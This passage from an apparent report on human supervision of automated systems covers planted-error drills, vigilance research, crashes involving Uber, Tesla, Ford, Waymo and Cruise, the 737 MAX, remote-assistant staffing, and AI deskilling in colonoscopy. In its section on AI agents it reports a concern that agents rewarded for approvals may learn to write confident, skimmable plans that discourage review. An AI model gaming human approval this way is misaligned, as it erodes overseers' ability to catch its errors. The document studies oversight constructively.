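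Knight's staff saw the problem almost immediately and took about 45 minutes to stop it. Citigroup's trader took about ten minutes to notice and less than four to stop. A bank can measure both times by planting an error and watching what happens. The damage it should expect is roughly

money at risk per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If a system can trade $2 million a minute, and staff take ten minutes to notice an error and five more to stop it, the bank has $30 million at risk. To limit that to $5 million, staff would have to notice and stop the error within two and a half minutes. Few teams could do that reliably, so the bank also needs a hard limit of $5 million.

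The planted error should pass through every system from the first screen to the last point before the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one by one and never testing how an order flowed across them. The bank can use a full copy of its systems, or block the planted orders at the final step so that none reaches an exchange. A few things make the test more realistic:

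- The monitoring staff do not know when it will happen, and it falls on a day when someone is covering for a colleague.
- One data feed is switched off.
- Some of the errors are just below the hard limits. An error above a limit tests only the limit, while one below it tests whether people notice.

An observer records when the error enters the system, when the first warning appears, when someone realizes something is wrong, and when the last bad order goes out. If warnings appear early but staff notice the problem late, the bank should cut the number of warnings or change who receives them. If staff notice the problem early but stop the orders late, they probably lack a clear rule, the authority to act, or a stop button that works the first time.

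The same test works for an AI agent that investigates fraud alerts. The bank adds known frauds to the queue, each with a coherent report that wrongly recommends clearing it, and holds the payments. The time to notice ends when a reviewer rejects one of these reports and asks whether there are others. The time to stop ends when the agent can no longer close alerts and staff have reopened the ones it closed by mistake.

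## Staffing the supervision of systems that act on their own

A fraud reviewer with a queue of alerts always has something to do, but someone supervising a self-driving car may watch it for weeks without seeing a serious mistake and then have two seconds to brake. Companies first tested these cars with a supervisor in the driver's seat. Driverless taxi services have replaced that person with staff in a control centre, who help when a car signals for it. The supervisor in the car tends to fail by not paying attention, while control-centre staff may lack context or get too many requests at once.

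### Why watching a reliable system is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are often watching the system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

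Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

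An operator who notices a fault may not be ready to deal with it. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant at once has no time for that. The plant is also probably behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice for a long time.

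Bainbridge's remedy depends on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the plant can safely run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can take over. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

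People also miss more failures when failures are rare, according to research cited in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.) Invented figures show how this can cancel out an improvement in the technology:

| Failures per 1,000 hours | Share the supervisor misses | Failures nobody catches |
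|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

The second system is ten times as reliable as the first but just as dangerous, because its supervisor has largely stopped paying attention. The third is safer than either, even though its supervisor is useless. The middle stage is awkward because the system is good enough that people stop watching it, but it still needs supervision.

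### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
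|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds off braking for one second |
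| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

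Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

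This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time.

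Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The second person could also notice hazards, and an operator is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the car.

Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but managers rarely looked at the video. Their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Finding that many violations in so few checks should have led managers to check every operator. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

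The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. The company's decisions matter more for anyone staffing such a job, because another operator would probably have looked away at a bad moment sooner or later, and the car had almost nothing else to protect a pedestrian.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Each person could spend at most four hours of a shift in that seat and had to take a break after two. Two hours is four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although a city street gives people more to look at than a control panel.

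### Ordinary drivers as supervisors

Millions of car owners now also supervise automated systems, but with no training, shifts or manager. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten or more. NHTSA concluded that the company's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot let drivers do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

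Crash statistics for these systems depend on how long after a handover to the driver a company still counts a crash. In 2026, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey published questions to NHTSA about Tesla's safety figures for its Full Self-Driving system. Those figures include crashes up to five seconds after the system disengages, while NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, the software may still have caused it, but Tesla's figures would leave it out.

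The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles on a motorway at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Both cars had a camera that tracked where the driver was looking.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance was too short for him to take in the stopped car ahead, but it reset the timer that would have triggered a warning after five seconds. Under such a rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, ignoring the road 96% of the time without a warning.

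Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. A car must detect when the driver looks away from the road for more than three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks back at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met these requirements should have detected his distraction.

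It is less certain that another warning would have saved the other driver. The Ford had already warned its driver twice in that half-minute, the second time eight seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen. If a driver keeps looking away after a warning, slowing the car would be safer than repeating the warning.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators tested this in a similar car, the system classified a person staring at a phone in that position as watching the road. The driver was also speeding and, the NTSB found, impaired by alcohol. A camera can detect where drivers are looking more easily than whether they are paying attention.

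Checking the driver's gaze is still better than relying only on pressure on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for such systems, and in March 2026 the NTSB called for one.

### What remote assistants can and cannot do

Driverless taxis largely avoid the vigilance problem because nobody has to watch a car that is driving well. But each time a request comes in, an assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, with the same lack of context that Bainbridge described.

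Most companies' remote assistants can only advise a car, but Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, where they need only a local driving licence. Messages between the overseas assistants and a car take an average of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds makes remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice. A car going 30 mph moves 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, but the delay matters much less if the car has already stopped to request advice.

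Assistants also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Advice about where a stopped car should go can matter as much as steering it, though Waymo emphasises that its assistants do not drive.

A crash involving a car from Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows why it can be safer for a system to wait for a person to step in. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused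 the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with red lights flashing and two stop signs extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, but there was no crash.

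The software had handled the situation correctly until it asked for help. The incident also casts doubt on the companies' assurances to Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether delay was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error, and a delay of a fraction of a second would probably not have hidden the signals of a stationary bus. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No". Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, which may have made the scene look more normal than it was.

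In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January 12 incident came a month after the recall. The NTSB is also investigating a later incident, on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*. The preliminary findings on the January 12 incident cannot show how many of the other incidents involved a wrong answer from an assistant, and those incidents may have had different causes.

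Waiting behind a school bus takes perhaps a minute, while driving past it could kill a child, so a single "No" should not be enough to make a car go. If one assistant wrongly answers "No" in 1% of such cases and a second makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both will be wrong in only 0.01%. Their errors would not be fully independent, since a blurred image would mislead both, but the question comes up so rarely that asking a second assistant would add little work.

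### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results suggest that removing the driver can be safer than asking one to supervise.

Waymo carried out the comparison itself, although a journal published it after peer review. The figures for human drivers depend on police reports and an adjustment for unreported crashes. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so the study could not show whether Waymo prevents deaths.

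A driverless car also carries fewer people who could be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Having fewer occupants could explain part of the overall fall in injuries, but not the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

The crash rate also measures the performance of the whole team. It reflects the times an assistant helped a car out of trouble, so it cannot show how well the software would do alone. It also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that do not cause a crash, like the one in Austin.

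### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would now give cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

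This is the company's own account, and the company did not say how long the queue was. But the cause it describes is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a queue can form.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is

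1,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 8.3

Each car is getting help less than 1% of the time, though that figure may be optimistic. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that its cars had remote help 2–4% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 cars would keep 20 to 40 assistants busy.

Nine assistants could keep up if requests came at regular intervals. In practice several cars will sometimes ask at once by chance, and the others have to wait. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, estimates how often this happens:

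| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1 seconds |

Adding three assistants, for a total of 12 on duty, cuts the average wait from 34 seconds to under two. The assistants are then idle about 30% of the time, but a manager who cuts staff to reduce that idle time will bring the queue back.

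The formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another, which is false during a power cut. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars still asked exactly once an hour, but all at the same instant. The average workload would still be 8.3 assistants, but with 12 on duty, the last car would wait almost 42 minutes.

A longer surge is worse. If each moving car starts asking for help ten times an hour, the company needs at least 83 assistants to keep up. Twelve assistants can answer 1,440 requests an hour, which is enough for only 144 moving cars. The other 856 would stand still, each for about 36 minutes at a time. The fleet would nearly reach that state in about 20 minutes.

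Ordinary peaks are easier to handle in a larger fleet because chance variations in requests partly cancel out. With 20,000 cars, an average of 167 assistants would be busy, and with 190 on duty, about 5% of requests would have to wait. But a power cut across the fleet's whole territory would cause many cars to request help at once, and a tenfold surge would require nearly 1,700 assistants.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also had a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

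The latest staffing figure is from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty. They worked in four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to the news site Interaksyon. Waymo had 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 per assistant. At that ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 assistants on duty.

If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car in a fleet of 3,000. How much spare capacity that leaves depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's office refused to disclose.

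No company is likely to pay 83 people to wait for a surge when 12 can handle a normal day. It can train other staff to help in an emergency, but it will have to rely mainly on reducing the number of requests. One assistant's answer about a junction where the traffic lights are out could serve every car that reaches it. Cars can pull out of traffic before requesting help, and those blocking an ambulance should go to the front of the queue. The company can also stop accepting new rides once the wait passes a set limit, say two minutes. It should rehearse these measures by sending a simulated surge to its control centres, because the problem will not show up on ordinary days, even over a year.

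### Do AI agents wear down their supervisors?

Office workers who use AI agents now have a job rather like the test driver's. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities needed to do it.

An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, the user starts approving them without much thought. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. If the developer then trains the agent using approvals as a sign of success, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

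Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. The transport cases give a rough test of several:

| Remedy | Evidence from transport |
|---|---|
| Make people stop and think before they approve a risky action | A second check might have caught the wrong answer in Austin |
| Save human attention for decisions that need it | Fewer routine confirmations would have shortened the queue in San Francisco |
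| Monitor reviewers for signs of inattention | Uber had cameras but rarely checked the video, and Ford's system accepted very brief glances |
| Use breaks, rotation and more than one person | Uber required more frequent breaks and brought back the second operator after the Tempe crash |
| Stop rewarding people for volume | None of these cases tested it |

There is strong evidence that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works, but much weaker evidence that supervising it makes them less capable. The Uber operator was not looking at the road, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. The NTSB has not reported that the assistant in Austin was tired or out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting damage partly on users' own reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with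 a language model. Neither shows that a supervisor has become worse at catching an agent's errors. The training loop is also a reasonable worry, but none of these accidents demonstrates it.

Some of the remedies conflict. Making assistants think for an extra 15 seconds about every request would raise the average workload in the staffing example from 8.3 to 12.5, so a team of 12 would fall steadily behind. Asking a second assistant to spend 30 seconds on the riskiest 2% of requests would add less than 0.2. The team could handle extra checks if the company limited them to questions like the one about the school bus.

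Mitchell and colleagues also recommend tests with planted errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A control centre can reduce this risk by planting only a few old video clips with known answers, so that no real car is waiting for a response, and by telling the assistant straight after each clip that it was a test.

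Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The Tempe and Ford crashes support their reply, since familiarity with those systems seems to have made people less watchful.

They also reject the view that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Waymo's crash record is some evidence against them, because its cars appear to be safer than human drivers with nobody watching most of them. But a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and request help, whereas stopping doesn't undo the damage after an agent has deleted a customer's records or sent a payment. Agents that can take such actions need limits that work without anyone watching, and enough people to respond when they request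 help.

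## Training people and keeping their skills

People who answer an AI's requests for help, or take over when it stops, need to know what the system does and where it fails. They need to practise working with it and with one another, and to keep the skills they would need without it. Airlines have the longest experience with this kind of training, and they learned much of what they know from accidents.

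### Pilots who did not know about a system

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On this flight, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The software kept pushing the nose down and the pilots kept pulling it up until they lost control.

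The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that this omission had made it harder for pilots to respond correctly. A different crew had faced the same fault on the plane's previous flight, cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely. But they did not record everything that had happened, so the next crew had no warning.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, traces the omission to Boeing's commercial aim of letting airlines move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and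 the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within a few seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. The FAA let the plane keep flying, even though its own analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On March 10, 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX cut the power to the tail motor as instructed, but the plane was going so fast that they could not turn the back-up wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. (American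 and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.)

Training could not make the original MCAS design safe. Before the 737 MAX flew passengers again, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors and push the nose down only once per event, and it required pilots to train in a simulator. Like the airlines, a hospital or bank that buys an AI system has a supplier with a reason to promise that staff will need little training. The buyer should ask for a list of everything the software can do without a person's approval, and for a new list after each update.

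### Crew resource management

On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned the fuel, but the plane ran out and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people aboard. In its 1979 report, the NTSB blamed the captain for not responding to the fuel level or to his colleagues' remarks about it, and the colleagues for either not fully grasping the danger or not making him see it. It recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive.

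Crew resource management grew out of this accident and several others in which a working or repairable plane crashed because the people aboard did not share what they knew. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United started the first full airline programme in 1981.

Flight crews practise by flying an entire trip in a simulator. The instructor introduces a fault and leaves the crew to deal with it. Afterwards, they watch a recording and discuss who knew what and when they said it. Many airlines teach junior pilots to challenge a captain in stages. The junior pilot first asks a question ("Have you seen the fuel?"), then states the danger, then proposes a specific action, and finally takes control if the captain does not respond and the plane is at risk. Captains practise asking for objections before they commit to a plan.

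Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001) and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators. The reviewers could not establish whether it prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure a change.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from surgery, where deaths are more common. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had adopted a similar programme with 34 that had not yet adopted it. Annual deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the first group and 7% in the second. The researchers did not choose the hospitals at random, and the programme included briefings and checklists, which may have helped on their own.

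These programmes teach people to challenge other people. A nurse who sees a doctor accept a wrong AI recommendation has a harder task, because the nurse has to contradict both the doctor and the AI. A team can practise this with the same stages, but evaluators would have to test whether it works.

### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented stalls. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was on a rest break, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people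 aboard.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its *Final Report* (2012) that the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. Keeping the nose and engine power steady would have been enough. But the failure surprised the pilots, and they never recognised the stall, even though the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then made matters worse by stopping when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept, and starting again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

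Teamwork broke down as well. The captain had left without clearly dividing the work between the co-pilots. At one point, one announced that he was taking control, and the other took it back without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was happening either.

The BEA found that the co-pilots in this accident had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Although people often cite the accident as an example of pilots losing skills to automation, this finding points to a skill the co-pilots had never learned. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

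A simulator experiment is better evidence on what pilots forget. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this holds in other jobs, practice sessions should concentrate on working out what is going on, because that skill may fade sooner than manual skills.

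### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on for some days and off for others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

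| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time.

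The doctors became much busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

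The mix of patients changed too. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may have missed part of the age difference. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The detection rate fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and some of that fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

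The detection rate on days with AI is another reason for doubt. Trials had led doctors to expect AI to raise detection by about 8 points, yet the rate with AI was 3 points lower than before doctors began using it. Either the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on, or something else, such as workload, lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

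Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI to support them. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it, and the effect might wear off.

The doctors also showed no sign of missing more of the dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before, though the cancer counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

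### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

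| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one but includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had been gaining experience for well over a year, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

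The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws its AI for good, but it would be less reassuring for one whose AI occasionally breaks down, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

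In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without AI, and doctors whose rates were already high seemed to improve there. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They also think studies of deskilling have varied too much to allow firm conclusions.

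Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation, and the newer studies don't make it more certain. A hospital should still measure how well its own doctors perform without AI, but it would be a mistake to turn off a useful AI because of this evidence.

### Trainees who start with AI

Early results suggest that training with AI can improve doctors' skills, despite the concern that trainees who always use it might never acquire the skills that experienced doctors already have. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The doctors trained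 with AI also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, although 38% of the times were missing. Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

The published confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is too narrow because it accounts for the 6,000 patients but not for there being only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned. Detection rates vary widely between doctors. Those of the seven less experienced doctors in Norway ranged from 22% to 46% before they used AI. With three doctors in each group, one unusually good doctor could produce a gap of 5 points.

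Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (2023) reported in *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* that six Japanese trainees in a randomised trial missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it. This shows that AI helps trainees while they are using it, but the trial did not test how well they performed after it was taken away.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement for the European endoscopy society by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, requires doctors to have basic competence before they use AI. It makes no recommendation on whether trainees should learn with AI from the start, because there is too little evidence. Until there is more, a training programme can alternate between teaching with and without AI, and check that trainees reach the required standard without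 it before they qualify.

### Does training before use work?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, 35 of which named training as a condition for working well with AI. It also found that studies that gave targeted training reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on AI, especially among novices.

This is weak evidence. The 35 papers reflect researchers' belief that training matters, and most did not test it. The review cites only three studies for the benefit to novices. To measure the effect, researchers would have to choose at random which staff to train, then give everyone the same AI. The trials in which AI-trained physicians followed planted errors did not make this comparison.

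The European curriculum has a similar weakness. The society had no prospective studies on which to base its statements about the training doctors need, such as learning about automation bias, although at least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement.

A single course may also suit some staff badly. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career used the AI as a safety net and had learned to ignore false alarms, while most of the oldest found it distracting and turned it off. The youngest group probably needs practice without AI, and the oldest may need fewer false alarms more than training. These groups are only rough types because the study had so few interviews, but a manager can check how staff use the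 system before deciding what to teach them.

The case for an introductory course rests mainly on common sense and accidents like those of the 737 MAX. Such a course is cheap, and people can't watch for a failure they have never heard of. There is much less reason to believe that a course alone will make them good at spotting wrong advice.

### When losing a skill matters

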